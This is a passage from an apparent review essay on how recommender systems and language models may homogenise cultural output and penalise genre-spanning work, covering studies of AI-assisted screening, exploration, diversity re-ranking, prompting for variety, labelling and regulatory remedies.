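Shared bias could come from the decisions that developers use for training. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people who serve together on screening panels come to share unstated ideas of what looks promising. A model trained on the panel's decisions learns those ideas and applies them to every later submission. A new member with different tastes can challenge a human panel, but a model's bias is harder to notice because its output looks like a principled judgment.

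The argument is plausible. The Italian academic panels penalised poor disciplinary fit even in candidates with strong records, and a model trained on such decisions could learn the same bias. But De Freitas and colleagues don't report testing a model trained on one panel's decisions. The training data also make the bias hard to correct. When a panel rejects an idea, usually nobody builds it, so no sales or other results show whether the panel was wrong. The hidden hybrid in the click-rate example had the same problem.

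Learning past preferences is also useful to the people who run these systems. Kireyev and others' system could find every finalist that contest sponsors had chosen while reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than a ranking by average expert score would require. Most of the gain came from weighting the experts' ratings to match sponsors' preferences, and little from the language model. The same reliance on past preferences may lead the system to overlook work that sponsors have not yet learned to like.

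### Screening with and without stated reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI advice affects human screeners in an MIT Solve experiment. Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 proposals for improving fairness in global health. GPT-4, which was not trained on past decisions for the experiment, recommended whether each proposal should pass and gave the criteria behind any recommendation to fail it. The screeners made some decisions without AI, some with only the recommendation, and some with both the recommendation and a written explanation.

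Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had AI advice, with or without an explanation. Explanations made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on factual criteria. On criteria that called for personal judgment, screeners followed the advice 12 points more often if it came with an explanation. Experts were as susceptible as volunteers. Unusual work is probably most exposed to this influence on criteria that call for judgment, because facts alone seldom settle whether a new combination makes sense.

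Following the advice more often did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later conference paper on the experiment, reports that screeners with either kind of AI advice outperformed those without it, but that explanations added no improvement. De Freitas and colleagues describe a 2026 version of the study in which only recommendations without explanations improved on human screening. The two accounts disagree about whether advice with explanations is better than no advice, but adding explanations did not improve decisions in either.

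According to the 2026 version, screeners who received explanations examined the proposals less closely and overrode the advice less often, even when the advice was wrong. The effect was strongest for borderline proposals. Mouse movements in the earlier analysis fit this account. Screeners who clicked more on recommendations to fail a proposal for factual reasons were more likely to override them, especially when they had an explanation.

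The conference paper also reports signs that explanations may make screeners more likely to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that AI-assisted screening harms misfit work. But a proposal can be unconventional without spanning categories, and 48 proposals from one competition is a small sample to generalise from. The finding is also about how explanations affect people, so GPT-4 need not have been biased against unconventional proposals. A persuasive reason to reject one may have been enough to stop a screener from looking further.

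## Tests of proposed countermeasures

Most remedies add variety to the items a recommender shows, the answers an assistant gives, or the people and programs that judge new work. This directly addresses only one of the four claims, that variety falls. It may not help work that fits no category, because a feed can also become more varied by alternating between specialists in different categories.

### Showing people unfamiliar work

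In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight concludes from a mathematical model of how tastes form that a recommender might serve its listeners better if it predicted their choices less accurately. People need several encounters with a strange style before they enjoy it, and too many encounters with any style make it stale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener's enjoyment of a familiar style is 5 out of 10, while enjoyment of a new style starts at 2 and rises by 1 with each play, up to 8. The new style averages 3.5 over a trial of four plays, so the system drops it, although the listener would have preferred it to the familiar style on the fifth play.

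A longer trial would fix that. Knight's other problem is harder to notice, because the system treats familiarity as quality and doesn't account for its own role in creating that familiarity. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, explains that such a system eventually stops trying new material. It may play a good song until the listener is sick of it, then switch to a poor one only long enough to confirm that it is poor. It never learns that the listener would enjoy the good song again after a break. Random errors help by giving listeners a break from their favourites and playing unfamiliar styles more often. In the model, long-run satisfaction rises with a moderate amount of error, then falls once the predictions carry too little information.

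Knight uses hip-hop as his example, arguing that a recommender in control of all music discovery in 1978 would have tested it on disco and funk fans, seen low engagement and dropped it. But nobody controlled all discovery. By his own account, hip-hop became America's best-selling genre even though black radio kept it at a distance for years after "Rapper's Delight" became a hit in 1979. The model describes what happens when listeners can find music only through the recommender. The evidence for it is 1,000 simulated runs with no real listeners.

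In the Netflix experiment, better prediction moved viewing from the biggest hits to less popular titles, which seems to be evidence against Knight's argument. But the experiment lasted 60 days, and Knight's argument is about tastes that take years to form. Aridor and colleagues also found that better prediction made subscribers rely more on recommendations. If Knight is right about how tastes form, that reliance gives the system more influence over what people will like later.

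Random error is a crude way to explore, and platforms can explore deliberately instead. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested this on one of the largest short-video services by reserving some slots for videos that were new or had few positive responses. Splitting only the users into groups would have missed much of the effect, because once a video becomes popular with the treated users, the recommender shows it to the control group too. The researchers therefore also split the videos, so that, for example, 5% of users explored their own 5% of the catalogue. A video lost access to the reserved slots after a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only what happened afterwards.

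The number of videos that then got more than 100 positive responses within a week rose by 119%. Over three months, the numbers of videos that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million responses each rose by about half. Creators in the exploration group also produced more videos that found an audience. Lack of exposure had evidently been holding back videos that people liked. This also counts against the fourth claim, at least for popularity, because a few reserved slots changed the pattern within three months.

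Exploration usually lowers engagement in the short run, so ordinary tests often make it look useless or harmful. Su and colleagues argue that the larger supply of successful videos improves users' long-term experience. They did not compare hybrids with specialists. Their system also chose new videos that resembled what people had already watched, so a video unlike anything in a user's history was less likely to be tried.

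A small amount of exploration may be enough to reveal hidden tastes. The sleep-reminder campaign in China boosted at most one of the roughly 400 videos that an average user was served in a day. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such boosts deliberately to discover what else users like. They argue that a system may change its recommendations only when the evidence passes some threshold, so a few ordinary clicks at a time can leave a mistake uncorrected. The extra late-night viewing in their experiment suggests that discovering what people like does not always benefit them.

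*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each person has a limit on exploration, beyond which more unfamiliar items stop helping or do harm. Because the limit varies, a platform that tracks only averages across users may push some of them past their limits without noticing.

### Ranking lists for variety

Another approach is to change how the system assembles a list. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, simulated users with confirmation bias, who tend to approve of items that match their existing interests and reject the rest. Each response moved the system's record of the user's interests toward or away from the item's categories. The starting data came from Ciao and Epinions, two review sites where users also have social links to one another. They tested four strategies:

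| Strategy | Category variety within a list (Ciao / Epinions) | Accuracy | Distance between connected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| More randomness for users with narrow interests | +6.6% / +6.7% | −2.4% / −3.7% | +8.0% / +2.4% |
| More weight on dislikes, less on likes | +5.7% / +6.4% | −2.1% / −2.7% | +4.9% / +13.0% |
| Re-ranking to avoid similar items | +15.5% / +7.4% | −0.6% / +3.3% | +1.0% / −3.9% |
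| Less weight on friends with extreme interests | +5.5% / +11.8% | −7.9% / −4.9% | +6.5% / +31.0% |

Re-ranking increased list variety the most on Ciao, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it barely changed how alike users became. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a Ciao user and the 300 most similar others was 0.96, and even the best strategy lowered it by only about 1%. Users can remain alike when their lists all become more varied in much the same way, as happened to Ana, Ben and Chloe.

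Re-ranking can also pass over hybrids. The rule starts with the best match, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of

(1 − θ) × match with the user − θ × similarity to the list so far,

where θ was 0.501. In the toy embedding, the first pick for a country fan at (1, 0) is a pure country song and the second is a pure rap song. The average direction of the list is now exactly that of the country-rap hybrid, so the hybrid gets the largest possible penalty for similarity. It scores −0.15, against 0.14 for another country song. If there are plenty of country songs, the finished list of 20 has 19 of them, one rap song and no hybrids. The list is more varied than before, and the misfit is no better off.

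The simulation provides little evidence about hybrids, since the vast majority of its items had only one category. Tang and colleagues also say that the strategies still need testing on real recommenders.

### Rewording the request

The easiest remedy for assistants is a different prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* expresses doubt that fixes of this kind would be enough. It tested a sampling method meant to increase variety, found that the answers were still much alike, and concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about prompts. They also cite a reanalysis of human ratings that found no evidence that the method increases variety. *Artificial Hivemind* did not test any change to training.

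They then tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about time" and of 11 similar requests, collecting 50 answers from each of 15 models. In one rewording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write, then do something different. They measured variety by the effective rank of the answers' embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers vary. The poet prompt made each model less repetitive but didn't move the models much further apart. It raised the effective rank from 17 to 29 within a single model and from 44 to 120 across all the models' answers together. For the models' average answers, the effective rank rose only from 6.5 to 8.1, and another measure showed no gain in variety.

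The effect on ideas is less clear. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the model could not classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those may be new metaphors, and others may be muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so we don't know whether the extra variety made the answers worse.

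Companies could add such wording to the hidden instructions that accompany every request, so that users would not have to type it themselves. But if every company used the same wording, their models might converge on a new answer, as many did on durian when Parikh asked for an unusual fruit.

*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of prompts, had a similar result. It tested 25 prompts on five models, using design problems such as an irrigation system. Most of the prompts were based on established creativity methods such as brainstorming. Short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas worked better than the elaborate methods, as did some that told the model to avoid its usual categories. But the five models' ideas were still similar, with a heavy bias toward digital technology.

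Part of the gain in novelty comes from how it was measured. Novelty was the distance from ideas that two plain prompts had produced, so those prompts could hardly score well. Prompts that asked for unconventional ideas also scored higher on a second, fairer measure, which compared each idea with those from all 25 prompts. Like the original Hivemind study, *IDEAFix* has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show that the shared space of ideas is narrower than the range people would produce.

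### Asking for several answers, and training for variety

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling in 2025. The user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a set with probabilities gives jokes closer to the range it learned. In their creative writing tests, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, without reducing factual accuracy or safety.

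To take invented numbers, suppose a model lists three metaphors for time and gives the river a probability of 60%, the thief 25% and the glacier 15%. A program that picks one at random in those proportions would give 40% of users something other than the river, but if users pick for themselves, many may still take the river. Lists do seem to bring out rarer ideas, as they did with Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors for time. But more varied suggestions do not necessarily lead to more varied work. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could ask for up to five AI ideas wrote stories that were almost as alike as those by writers who could ask for only one.

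Changing the training would remove the need for special requests. The usual method rewards whichever answer raters prefer, even if the model gives it nearly every time. In 2025 Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta modified this method by training the model to prefer a good, rare answer to a poor, common one. They reported 75% more diversity in stories at similar quality. This shows that training can help, which the Hivemind study did not establish, but it does not show that only training can help. If several companies rewarded rarity in the same way, each model's answers could become more varied but remain similar to those of other models.

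All these methods address the claim that variety falls. The tests did not measure whether the additional answers crossed genres or whether readers saw them as a new kind of work.

### Changing the labels

Platforms could also let artists choose their own labels, hide labels from the audience, attach several labels to each work, or record how well each work fits each category. These remedies respond to the claim that works that fit categories poorly rank lower, and the case for them is mostly inferred from human markets.

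Letting makers choose their own labels has the broadest support, because Ahn and colleagues' meta-analysis found that spanning categories does less harm when insiders make the link to a category. However, artists may choose tags for reach instead of accuracy, as the music manager Danny Kang said Lil Nas X had done with "Old Town Road". The blind wine tastings and the Prosper natural experiment support hiding labels, since both suggest that perception alone can cause a penalty. Hidden labels would still influence a model trained on past ratings.

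The case for giving a work several labels is weaker. Several labels let people find a country-rap song under both genres, but they also make the mixture obvious, and mixing genres tends to hurt a song when people notice it. A platform might avoid this by using all the labels for search and showing none beside the song. Degrees of membership in a genre are easy to produce, since GPT-4 can already score how typical a book is of its genre. An experiment would have to test whether a recommender that used such scores would treat hybrids better.

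Adding labels might also help keep categories changing. When Tang and colleagues raised the number of categories in an artificial dataset from 5 to 14, lists became more varied and users less alike. Some of this is arithmetic, because the highest possible entropy rises from 1.6 to 2.6. The program also assigned the categories at random, so the result doesn't show whether people would adopt new ones.

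### Editors, broadcasters and regulators

Personalized systems tailor recommendations to each user. Public service broadcasters such as the BBC also aim to give a whole population some common experience of varied work. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) turns this aim into a measure. Editors first choose categories that deserve more attention, such as films by women or music from outside the West. The measure then estimates each user's familiarity with a category as the share of its items that the user is likely to see before leaving the list, and multiplies these figures across all users.

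If three listeners each have a familiarity of 0.5, commonality is 0.5³ = 0.125. If their familiarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is the same but commonality is 0.045. If one listener sees nothing from the category, commonality is 0. A platform therefore can't score well by sending all the reggae to reggae fans. In tests on film, music and book data, the measure captured something that existing measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not. These tests compared algorithms on stored data, so they don't show how an audience would respond.

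Commonality and collective diversity can conflict. If everyone hears the same twenty reggae songs, commonality rises and listeners become more alike. Commonality also depends on a list of categories, though Ferraro and colleagues want editors to revise the list with people who know the field and to include work at the margins of genres. An editor could make country trap a promoted category before any database listed it.

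Human curators alone are not enough, since people kept hip-hop off the radio and took "Old Town Road" off the country chart. Curators help most when they differ from one another and from the algorithm. The same applies to judges. The studies of Italian panels and stock analysts make it reasonable to send unusual work to reviewers with unusual backgrounds. Different AI models share some errors when used as judges, and *Think-Probe-Respond*, a method that reads a model's internal numbers, did little to improve accuracy.

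The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms, such as YouTube and TikTok, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. The way a platform presents this option can limit its use, even among people who want it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop resetting it when users reopened the app.

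The option could also reduce variety. A feed without profiling may show what is newest or most popular, and Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that a popularity list would make Netflix viewing much less diverse. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and others in which switching people to a chronological feed substantially reduced their use of the platform, so many people may not want to keep the option on. The law most clearly helps with the fourth claim, because a person who dislikes what a recommender has learned can stop using it without leaving the platform.

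### When sameness is better

Some answers should be the same every time. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) sorts tasks by their purpose. Variation is valuable in brainstorming and portraying different groups of people, but it is usually an error in a factual answer and a gap in a safety rule. One request can call for both consistency and variation. A person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same safe dosages as everyone else, along with a range of possible treatments. A setting that made the whole answer more random would vary the dosages too.

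Even in creative work, some measured diversity is noise. In Davey and colleagues' multilingual study, for example, gibberish counted as variety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites evidence that a higher temperature adds more incoherence than novelty. A system that maximized the distance between its answers might therefore produce nonsense.

To measure diversity, someone has to decide which differences count. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the story began with a male nurse, more of the relationships were same-sex. A measure of vocabulary or plot could rate these stories as varied without detecting this pattern. A measure of the characters' gender would detect it, but not repetitive plots. Rios-Sialer concludes that diversity has meaning only relative to a context,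 and that the people affected should specify what matters to them.

A country singer may want recommendations to include more kinds of country, a broadcaster may want more languages, and a country-trap artist may want more songs that cross genres. A platform cannot maximize all of these in a list of 20 songs. If it defaults to the categories already in its database, it will measure variety by existing genres and count a re-ranked list with 19 country songs, one rap song and no hybrids as an improvement.
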